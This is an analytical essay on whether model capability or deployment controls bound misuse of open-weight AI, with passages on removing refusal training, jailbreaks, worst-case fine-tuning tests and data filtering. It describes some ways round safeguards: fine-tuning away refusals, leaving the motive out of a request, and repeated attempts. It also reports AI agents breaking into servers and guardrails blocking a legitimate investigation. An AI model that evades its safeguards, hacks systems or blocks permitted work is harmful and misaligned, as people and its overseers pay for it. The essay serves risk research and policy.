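# Do the limits of the models, rather than controls on their use, now bound what open-source AI communities can do?

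## What does the claim say, and how could it be tested?

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model. These parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. People who have the weights and a suitable computer can run their own copy of the model without an account with the company that made it, and the company cannot see what they use it for.

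A common view is that only the ability of public models limits what open-source AI communities can do. If that is right, filters and identity checks achieve very little, and the thing to watch is how good the next public model will be. People who say this may mean any of three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

### Open and closed models

Users can reach a closed model only through its provider's website, app, or application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests to the model. The weights stay on the provider's machines. Anthropic's Claude models work this way.

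The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access, from models used only inside the company that made them to models published with their training data and code and no restrictions on use. Some providers of closed models let customers fine-tune them, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples so that it does a particular job better or behaves differently. The provider still keeps the weights and can withdraw access to the model, but it permanently loses that power if it publishes the weights.

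Many people call open-weight models "open source", though most do not meet the usual definition. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains that definition, also asks for detailed information about the training data, which developers of open-weight models usually don't release. This distinction matters less for questions of misuse. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that access to the weights matters more than the licence terms, because developers can do little to enforce those terms. They cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

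Deployment controls are safeguards that a provider applies while serving a model, such as checking customers' identities, filtering requests and answers, monitoring for abuse and banning accounts. They work only when people use the model through the provider. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone running the model can easily switch it off. The developer also cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written.

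Built-in safeguards are part of a model's weights. A developer may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. These safeguards remain when the model is published, but users can then alter the weights. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them burdensome.

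Before either kind of safeguard comes into play, the developer has made a release decision: to publish the weights, delay them, publish a weakened version or keep the model closed. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, give the Chinese model GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Selected security partners tested it first, access through an API came next, and the weights followed once safety evaluations were complete. (Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, is a co-author of the framework, so this is partly a developer's account of its own conduct.)

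### Who the open-source communities are

Volunteers make up a large part of open-source communities, as the phrase suggests. Most sharing happens on Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than two million models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) sorts its downloads by type of publisher. Between January and August 2025, models from individuals with no stated affiliation drew 38.7% of downloads, and models from companies drew 37.0%. Community groups accounted for 9.6%, universities for 9.2% and non-profits for 5.4%. Up to 2022, the companies' share had been 69.2%. These figures cover image and speech models as well as language models, and they show only who published the downloaded models. There is no comparable count of users, who include researchers, firms, hobbyists and criminals.

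Intermediaries now work between the original developers and the users, compressing models to fit smaller machines or repackaging them for popular software. Three such groups accounted for over 22% of recent downloads in the same study. This division of labour can also make misuse easier, because a user need not know how to remove a safeguard if someone more skilled has already done so and posted the result. On Hugging Face, a search for "abliterated", the usual word for models edited so that they stop refusing requests, returns more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

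"What the public models can do" may refer to the best open-weight model or to the one a typical user runs, and their capabilities can differ greatly. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and found that those with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up roughly 75% of downloads. Kimi K2, a popular large model that Longpre and colleagues mention, has a trillion parameters. Download counts are only a rough guide to use, since automated software fetches small models repeatedly, while a company may download a large one once and serve it to thousands of people.

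### Three versions of the claim

The view that ability rather than control limits open-source users can mean any of the following:

- (a) Safeguards on a published model do not stop a determined user.
- (b) Controls on closed models make no difference to what people can do overall.
- (c) Harm from public models is low because those models are too weak to do much damage.

Experts most often make statement (a), about published safeguards. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that with an open-weight model "those safeguards are gone". The statement concerns a single model and its user, and it can be tested fairly directly by giving a skilled person the weights, some computing power and some time, and seeing whether the protections survive. The word "determined" matters because, as Bengio and colleagues note, many users lack the skill or the incentive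 to remove safeguards, and the worry is about those who have both.

Statement (b) covers everyone and all the models they might use. Testing it requires comparing what people achieve now with what they would achieve if closed models had no controls. An episode from 2026 shows why this comparison is needed. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to investigate, but the guardrails on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models blocked its reverse engineering as if it were an attack. It used open-weight models instead. The controls changed which model the investigators used, but their effect on what the investigators could accomplish depends on how much worse the open models were at the job.

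Tse and colleagues implicitly reject (b). They recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because they think restricted access reduces the risk. The two thresholds would not need to differ if controls on closed models did nothing.

The size of the harm is the subject of (c), which can be false even when the public models are far from the best, because a model that is mediocre by current standards may still be good enough to help with something terrible. Bengio and colleagues state the sensible part of (c) as a condition, that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous". Someone then has to show that a given model meets this condition, which is harder than showing that it doesn't. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that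 David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the research institute Mila, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal danger but cannot establish safety.

Claim (a) can be true while (b) and (c) are both false. Suppose a public model's safeguards can be removed in an afternoon, while a much stronger closed model is behind controls that mostly work. Then (a) is true, because the public model's safeguards stop nobody who is determined. But (b) is false, because lifting the closed model's controls would let people do more, and (c) may be false too, because the public model may already be strong enough to do serious damage.

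### Loosening one limit at a time

The concept of a binding constraint makes this claim precise. A limit binds if loosening it, with everything else held fixed, would let people do more. A locked gate in an open field does not bind, because people can already walk around it. Two limits can bind at once, and then there is no good answer to which one is "the" limit.

A small example shows how this happens with AI models. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose an open-weight model succeeds at some harmful task 10% of the time and has no effective control on its use. A closed model would succeed 40% of the time, but its provider's controls let through only 5% of such attempts. A user who picks the better route then has a usable success rate of

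max(0.10, 0.40 × 0.05) = max(0.10, 0.02) = 0.10.

The closed model is four times as capable, yet the user is better off with the open one. The table shows the effect of changing the starting conditions one at a time.

| Change | Open model's success | Closed model's success without controls | Share of attempts let through | Usable success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| Remove the closed model's controls | 10% | 40% | 100% | 40% |
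| Publish an open model as capable as the closed one | 40% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Loosen the controls a little | 10% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Block every attempt on the closed model | 10% | 40% | 0% | 10% |
| Suppose the open model had never appeared | none | 40% | 5% | 2% |

Removing the controls raises usable success from 10% to 40%, and so does a better open model. Both limits therefore bind, so "capability rather than controls" is a false choice. The owner of the closed model could lift both limits at once by publishing its weights. The capability of public models depends partly on such release decisions, so it is odd to contrast capability with controls.

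The rows where nothing changes explain much of the appeal of (b). Tightening the closed model's controls from 5% to zero has no effect, because the user was not relying on that model. Loosening them has no effect either until they let through more than 25% of attempts (0.10 divided by 0.40), at which point the closed model becomes the better choice. By contrast, even a small improvement in the open model changes the result. For small changes, then, only the open model's ability matters, but removing the controls entirely would also change the result. An argument about binding constraints should therefore state how far it assumes each limit is loosened.

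Removing all the controls makes a difference whenever the closed model is better than the open one. If the open model catches up, the difference disappears and (b) becomes true of that task. The time this takes is the lag between closed and open models. The last row of the table shows the marginal risk of a release, meaning what it adds to the risk that existing models and other tools already pose. Here the open model raises usable success from 2% to 10%.

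The formula is crude because it assumes that the user sticks to one model and tries only once. Someone might take the harmless-looking parts of a job to a closed model and the rest to an open one. They might also try repeatedly. If the user can recognise a success and each try is independent, ten tries give at least one success about 65% of the time with the open model (1 − 0.9^10) and about 18% of the time with the controlled closed model. A closed-model provider that notices the pattern may also close the account long before the tenth try. Zhang asks whether five tries or a hundred in a formal evaluation would better reflect an attacker's time and money.

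### What else an outcome needs

Even a successful answer from a model rarely causes harm by itself. Zhang lists six things that determine what a would-be attacker can do with a model: technical skill with AI systems, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment and other infrastructure, money, and time. Any of these can limit an attacker even when the model does not. Zhang cites Ouagrham-Gormley (2014), who identified a binding constraint on weapons programmes in tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down.

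Suppose a model produces a correct plan 10% of the time and a given person could carry out a correct plan 1% of the time. The overall chance of success is 0.1%. A model that is right 40% of the time raises it to 0.4%, and so does practice that makes the person four times as likely to carry out a correct plan. The model and the person's skill are therefore both binding limits. But if the person cannot obtain the materials, the chance is zero with either model, and access to materials is the only binding limit.

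Skill is a special case because a model can supply some of it. Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance from having the model, and it depends on how skilled the person already is. An expert may need little help, but a beginner may need the model to supply most of the missing skill, which a weak model cannot do. Hardware can also limit what people can do with a model. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise.

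Zhang's six attributes describe what people are able to do and leave out intent, which also affects how much harm is observed. If few people want to carry out a particular attack, a large rise in ability may not lead to any recorded attacks for years. A lack of recorded harm is therefore weak evidence for (c), because the models may be too weak, but it may also be that few people want to misuse them or that those who do lack materials.

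## Why did weak models seem to be the main limit up to 2025?

The idea that public models were too weak to do much damage formed between 2019 and 2025. Developers kept releasing models amid warnings of misuse, and researchers mostly struggled to show that the models had made anything worse.

### Early releases and the first agents

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a family of four language models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Kimi K2 is more than 600 times larger than the biggest of them. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce disinformation in bulk, so it published the smallest model first and the larger ones in stages until November. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI found no evidence of misuse during the release. GPT-2 may have been too weak to interest propagandists, but OpenAI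 also could not see what people did with the copies they downloaded.

Meta tried a different approach in March 2023 with its language model LLaMA. Researchers could download the weights if they filled in a form and accepted a licence for non-commercial use. The weights quickly leaked, and two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive to express concern. After the leak, people could get the weights without Meta's permission, and what they could do with LLaMA depended on how good it was and on their own skill and hardware. Few of them could have trained a better model. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to train its successor, Llama 2, would have cost around $6 million at early-2024 cloud prices.

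That spring many people also tried Auto-GPT, a free program that turned a language model into an agent by prompting it repeatedly to plan and carry out steps towards a goal. It often got stuck repeating the same steps. Someone gave a version called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity, and it looked up nuclear weapons, posted threats on Twitter and got no further. Anyone could run these agents, yet they achieved very little, which seemed to show that the obstacle was the models' lack of ability. But they are poor evidence about open-weight models because, although the program was open, it usually ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 through an API, and OpenAI could have cut off users' access.

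Even in these early years, the weakness of open models prevented harm in some tasks but not in image generation. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in August 2022. Users easily got around its filters, and pornography made with offshoots of the model soon spread across the internet, some of it showing real people who had not consented. Stable Diffusion was crude by later standards, but it was good enough to make these images.

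### The argument over stronger models

Critics of open release could base their case on the dangers of future models. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that the models of their day were arguably not yet capable enough for the most extreme harms, such as new biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, but they worried about later models. Release is irreversible, and people who want to exploit a flaw have reason to ignore a corrected version. Users can also fine-tune a model to add abilities it lacked on release, so the developer's safety tests may not hold for the modified version.

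Seger and colleagues doubted that opening highly capable models would help defenders more than attackers, as publishing the code has done with ordinary open-source software. Finding a model's flaws takes a lot of time and money, fixes are rarely straightforward, and nobody can make the people who build on a model adopt them. They recommended that developers keep some future models closed at first, and perhaps open them once society could cope better with the risks.

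Kapoor and colleagues wanted warnings like these to rest on a comparison with what people could already do. Their framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, both technical and legal.
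4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences. The comparison may be with closed models, web search or older software.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the added risk, including by using AI themselves.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to two kinds of misuse, the first of which was the automated search for security flaws in software. Attackers already had tools for this, such as programs that feed software malformed input until it fails, and defenders used the same tools to find and fix flaws. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated this search with open models. When they gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 a piece of vulnerable code, both identified the flaw. The provider of a closed model would also struggle to tell an attacker's request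 from a defender's, so keeping the model closed might not stop the attacker. They judged the marginal risk to be low.

By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added considerably to the existing risk of people making sexual images of others without their consent, and they saw no easy defence. Abusers had made such images with Photoshop for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 with older techniques. But people could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and once someone shared the fine-tuned model, others could use it with little skill. Many of these models could run on an iPhone or a MacBook.

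Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in all but one, which dealt with AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks was among the six incomplete analyses because it did not establish how common malware attacks already were or compare open models with closed ones. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study was not necessarily wrong, but did not by itself show that open models had increased the risk.

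That caution is easy to overlook because "no evidence of added risk" sounds a lot like "no added risk". The favourable verdict on software flaws also rested on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders, whereas Seger and colleagues expected such a change. The two groups therefore disagreed less about the models of 2023 than about how much a developer should worry about later ones before anyone could test them. The framework was of limited help with that question. Its creators acknowledged that it could not account for unforeseen risks and offered no way to weigh a release's risks against its benefits.

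The US government took up the question in 2024, after an executive order asked the Commerce Department for advice. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected 332 public comments. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be. NTIA recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act, possibly by restricting access to some models. In the accompanying fact sheet, NTIA (2024) advised against restrictions for "currently available systems", which left open the possibility of restricting future systems.

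NTIA warned that waiting carried a risk: unless research and monitoring improved, evidence that justified restrictions might arrive only after developers had built or released the dangerous models. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) adds that marginal risks would be extremely difficult to quantify even if someone could predict a model's performance perfectly. Among other steps, the agency proposed measuring the lag between closed and open models. If closed models reach a dangerous ability first, that lag is the time officials have to react.

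By February 2025 the most talked-about open model was R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek's hidden security risks foreshadow AI's future* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks found R1 particularly easy to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring its safety training. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of SentinelOne, still thought the risks from the weights were mostly theoretical, because "all this thing can do is export output text". He was talking mainly about risks to companies that adopt such models, but the same reasoning applies to misuse, because weak safeguards matter little when a model can't do much. Stamos did not expect this to last, and said that models able to read a user's screen and fetch things from the web would be much more concerning.

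### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Until 2025, most judgements that a public model was too weak were based on the version its developer had released. OpenAI tested whether its models were too weak more directly that year, before it published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made the larger model as capable as they could in biology and cyberattacks, then measured the result.

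The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further. The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero while it kept its general abilities, so its built-in safeguards would not have stopped such an attacker. They then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles, and tried other ways to improve each version's performance.

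The team ran the test partly to find out whether the altered model would reach the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls High, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second aim was to find out whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already do with open models, so the team compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They also compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. In biology they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what someone might get out of a closed model by evading its controls.

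*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI published with the models, gives more detail on the tests and the human scores. The table combines the two accounts.

| Test | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on biological threats | Experts: about 20% | Altered gpt-oss beat the experts and roughly matched the three open rivals |
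| Multiple-choice questions on tacit laboratory knowledge | Strong expert: 63%; experts' consensus answers: 80% | All models scored between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Median expert: 42%; experts' consensus: 54% | All models scored below both |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Strong expert: 36.4% | All models scored below |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | No measured score | Altered gpt-oss scored 3 points below o3 |
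| Attacks on five simulated networks | No measured score | All models scored 0% without help |

A "strong expert" here is one at the 80th percentile of the specialists tested. The models did well on written knowledge and worse on working out why an experiment had failed, even though Wallace and colleagues had trained gpt-oss specifically for that. None of the tests measured how much a model helped a beginner working in a laboratory, as trials of biological uplift do.

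The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three biology tests. (In the model card, which covers the final version of gpt-oss, o3 leads on tacit knowledge too.) SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests for the study. On average, the altered model performed about as well as o3 on these and about three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was also clearly better than all three open rivals at finding errors in unpublished procedures. The authors concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability to what open models offered, without significantly advancing it.

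Further training improved the model much less at computer attacks. The altered model's score on professional puzzles was within the margin of error of the original's. Other methods, such as having the model choose among several possible next steps, never added more than four percentage points. On the simulated networks, a model had to plan an attack and chain several exploits together. The authors thought a human professional could do this in every case, but no model did it without help. Wallace and colleagues imply that models had some success when the testers gave them hints, while Agarwal and colleagues report none.

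An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated how far this would help with the professional puzzles by fitting a curve to their results:

share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for the similarity between attempts. When α is 1, the formula treats attempts as independent. A lower α means that each extra attempt helps less, because a model that has failed once tends to fail in the same way again. On this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the puzzles. The paper suggests that a well-funded group might accept that many attempts when searching public code for flaws on its own machines. The number would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

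The altered model remained below High in both fields, and OpenAI released gpt-oss. SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before publication and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as most urgent.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against a baseline that kept changing and decided to release it without external oversight. The second objection is only partly answered by the use of outside reviewers, who could criticise the method but had no say in the release. The first is well founded. When the tests began, DeepSeek R1-0528 was the main open model for comparison. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 appeared during the work, and Agarwal and colleagues say these two were advanced enough that gpt-oss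 would not significantly raise the level of open models in biology. Part of the case for release therefore depended on what other companies had published a few weeks earlier. Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of small increases can add up to a dangerous level.

### What a negative result can establish

A finding that a model is too weak holds only for that model and for the effort made to draw out its abilities. OpenAI made a serious effort, using training methods that few attackers could match in 2025, but Wallace and colleagues list several reasons someone might do better. Their training data was fairly small and contained no attacks on previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were basic, and other researchers had got better results by dividing a job among several cooperating agents. OpenAI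 had also filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's original training data, and the team did not test what putting it back would do. They had some reason to expect little improvement, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biological training data OpenAI had not filtered in the same way.

The comparison with other open models favored gpt-oss, as the authors acknowledge. They altered gpt-oss but not its rivals, and they gave it a browser that most of the rivals lacked. These advantages strengthen the conclusion that gpt-oss added little, but they also mean the tests understate what a skilled attacker could have done with Kimi K2 or Qwen 3.

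The weights of gpt-oss will not change, but the tools and training methods that people can apply to them will improve, so a result from August 2025 becomes less reassuring each year. In the hacking tests, the model failed because it managed its time badly, misused tools, ignored hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. The paper treats these general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks as more important than gaps in security knowledge. A developer that trains a better general-purpose agent will tend to reduce these weaknesses without intending to build a hacking tool.

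The study also gives little support to the broader view that controls on closed models make no difference. OpenAI had already decided to treat ChatGPT Agent, a closed system from July 2025, as High in biology. It did so as a precaution, without proof that the system had passed the threshold, but it saw no need to do the same for gpt-oss, even after expensive changes to the model. If ChatGPT Agent was more capable in biology, its controls restricted abilities that users could not get by downloading gpt-oss.

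Later models have made several of these conclusions out of date. Stamos remarked that R1 could only output text, but within months another open model, gpt-oss, could browse the web and run commands. Zhang notes that Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, set the best results of its time in agentic search and browsing. In December 2025, another open model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning tests. Neither result shows that an open model has become dangerous in biology or cyberattacks, but o3 is no longer a useful stand-in for the best models people can download.

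Wallace and colleagues also wrote that the leading models of 2025 were well below the High level in cyberattack capability and struggled to complete complex operations from start to finish. This is no longer true of closed models. Zhang reports that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's real servers in 2026. The reassurance in biology has weakened too. In February 2026, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model then on sale to the public, would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

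The measurements of gpt-oss remain valid, but they cover only that model. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, published open models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss and presented no comparable tests.

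## Which safeguards still work after a model's weights are published?

Publishing a model's weights affects each of its safeguards differently. Filters and account bans work only on the provider's servers, so they don't cover copies that people run themselves. Refusal training is published with the weights, but anyone who has them can undo it, which is why OpenAI removed the refusals from gpt-oss before testing it. The safeguards that last longest work by making the model less capable, so it is hard to say whether they are controls on its use or limits of the model.

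### Filters, monitoring and bans

A developer that publishes a model's weights can also sell access to the model as a service, as Z.ai does with its GLM models, but its deployment controls cover only the service. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that an organisation running GLM-5.2 itself has to take over access control, logging, monitoring and enforcing its own rules. Criminals who run the model have no reason to do that work, though hospitals and banks have good reasons to.

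Once a model's weights are published, deployment controls work only if the person running the model wants them. Some developers now publish tools for people who do. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes Shieldstral, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Mistral claims that Shieldstral matches models seven times its size. A firm could place it between an open model and the firm's customers, who would then face much the same obstacle as users of a closed model.

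Closed models are not secure either. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (tricks that work across many kinds of harmful request) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can patch their models for every user at once, whereas people who have downloaded GLM-5.2 can keep using the unpatched version.

Many people who use an open-weight model never download the weights. The largest models need expensive hardware, so users often reach them through a service run by the developer or a hosting company. Controls can still work on these users if the company running the service applies them.

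### Licences and takedowns

A licence can forbid harmful uses, though many don't. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the model for any purpose. Stricter terms are hard to enforce, but they can still influence companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect.

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can also delete a model. Deletion doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that it can make a model much harder to get. Özcan and colleagues note that copies spread quickly after a release. A takedown is therefore probably most useful in the first hours, or for an obscure model that few people have saved.

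Deleting an altered version of a model is even less useful if the original remains online, because someone can alter the original again. But that takes some skill, so the deletion may stop a casual user looking for a ready-made file.

### What refusal rates measure

Anthropic altered GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, to weaken its refusals, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the altered model could still perform most normal tasks.

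Even so, developers and testers often describe a model's safety by the share of harmful requests it refuses. For open models, that share ranges from almost none to almost all. SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, tested GLM-5.2 in 2026 through Z.ai's own service. The model refused none of the tasks in offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology, which can serve both research and weapons. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the cyber benchmark on it.

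Mistral claims a very different result for Large 4, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The company reports an average refusal rate of 96.6% across three public tests, according to the Russian-language article *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* on the technology site iXBT. Mistral says this is the highest rate of any open model.

Two other evaluations help explain the spread. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The security company Irregular later tested GLM-5.3 on simulated attacks, as reported in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

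| Tester | Model | Requests | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | GLM-5.2, on Z.ai's service | Offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks | None |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, on CAISI's servers | 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose | Most |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, on CAISI's servers | 10 tasks in developing software exploits | None |
| Irregular | GLM-5.3 | Simulated network attacks | None |
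| Mistral | Large 4 | Three public sets of harmful requests | 96.6% on average |

GLM-5.2 refused most requests in one of its three rows and none in the other two. The wording of the requests probably accounts for much of the difference. CAISI gave each of its 30 requests a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. In the ten exploit tasks, all of which GLM-5.2 attempted, it received a flawed version of the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and had to build an attack on it. Security researchers do this legitimately, and nothing in the tasks revealed a criminal motive. A user who leaves out the motive may therefore not need to alter the model to avoid refusals.

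In CAISI's biology tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. Publicly known jailbreaks did not help much and often made its answers less detailed.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of refusal training. CAISI tested the American models as publicly deployed, with their providers' filters on, while GLM-5.2 had only the protections in its weights. SaferAI's tests ran on Z.ai's service, where Z.ai could have blocked the tasks even if the model did not refuse them. The absence of refusals in SaferAI's tests therefore reflects how Z.ai ran its service as well as how it trained the model.

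Mistral's 96.6% is an average of three tests. Two of them, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, measure how well a model resists attempts to make it comply with harmful requests. The third, AgentHarm, may matter most to would-be attackers, because it tests whether a model with access to tools will carry out malicious tasks that take several steps. If the average weights the tests equally, a model could refuse everything on the first two, comply with about 10% of the agent tasks, and still score 96.6%.

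The refusal rate offers even less protection against repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, the model would have about a 50% chance of complying at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.966^20). The real chance is lower, because a model that refuses one request tends to refuse similar ones, but nobody limits attempts on a private copy. Mistral warns that the guardrails on its API do not carry over to self-hosted copies.

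All these refusal rates apply to the original weights. Once someone alters Large 4, its refusal rate is unknown until a tester measures it again. GLM-5.2 already refused none of SaferAI's tasks, but an altered copy might still be more dangerous, because it might answer the openly malicious requests that the original refused or gain new skills from further training. CAISI tested no altered versions and calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

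Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. They measured it in two families of open models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and found that it widened as the models got larger. Small models had little dangerous ability for their safeguards to suppress. As models improve, a high refusal rate therefore becomes a worse guide to what a determined user could get from them, though refusals still matter for the many people who run a model without modifying it.

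### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can try to prevent a model from learning dangerous knowledge instead of training it to withhold that knowledge. Models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn from trillions of words or pieces of words. Casper and colleagues note that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Methods that make a finished model resist tampering have had limited success. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that existing ones struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.

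O'Brien and colleagues instead trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, and removed text about dual-use biology from the pretraining data for some of them. They used a keyword list to flag suspicious documents, then a trained classifier to choose which of those to discard. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the model. It also removed many harmless documents, according to Casper and colleagues.

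The filtered models did much worse on questions that stand in for knowledge of biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, roughly the length of 2,000 books. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, and they resisted for more than ten times as long as models protected by the earlier methods.

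This is the best evidence that a safeguard can remain useful after publication, but the attack was modest. By a common rule of thumb, training a model of this size on 300 million tokens would take one data-centre chip less than a day. The well-funded attacker that OpenAI assumed in its gpt-oss tests could train for much longer, although finding enough suitable text might be harder than paying for the computing.

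The filter could also be bypassed without training the models. When the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might, the models could use it. They lacked certain facts but could still read and reason, so they can help a person who already has the relevant documents understand them. The filter protects more when the information is hard to find or the user does not know what to look for.

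O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering should be one of several layers of defence. The provider of a closed model could also block the search tool or screen what it returns. With a published model, the user controls most of those other layers, so protection depends more on the filter.

It is also uncertain how well the method works on larger models. Large 4 has about 145 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. A bigger model may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether such models need more extensive filtering. They also raise the possibility that a model could work out dangerous knowledge from harmless text, since language models can draw general conclusions from scattered information. A developer may not discover that the filter failed until after months of training, and might then have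 to start again.

OpenAI's filtering of the data for gpt-oss, which made little apparent difference to the model's biology scores, is a discouraging precedent. Casper and colleagues count it as a failure of that particular filter. They suspect that success depends on the details, but developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing they spent on the task, which makes a precise comparison difficult. (O'Brien is an author of both papers, so their favourable view of filtering is not an independent assessment of *Deep Ignorance*.)

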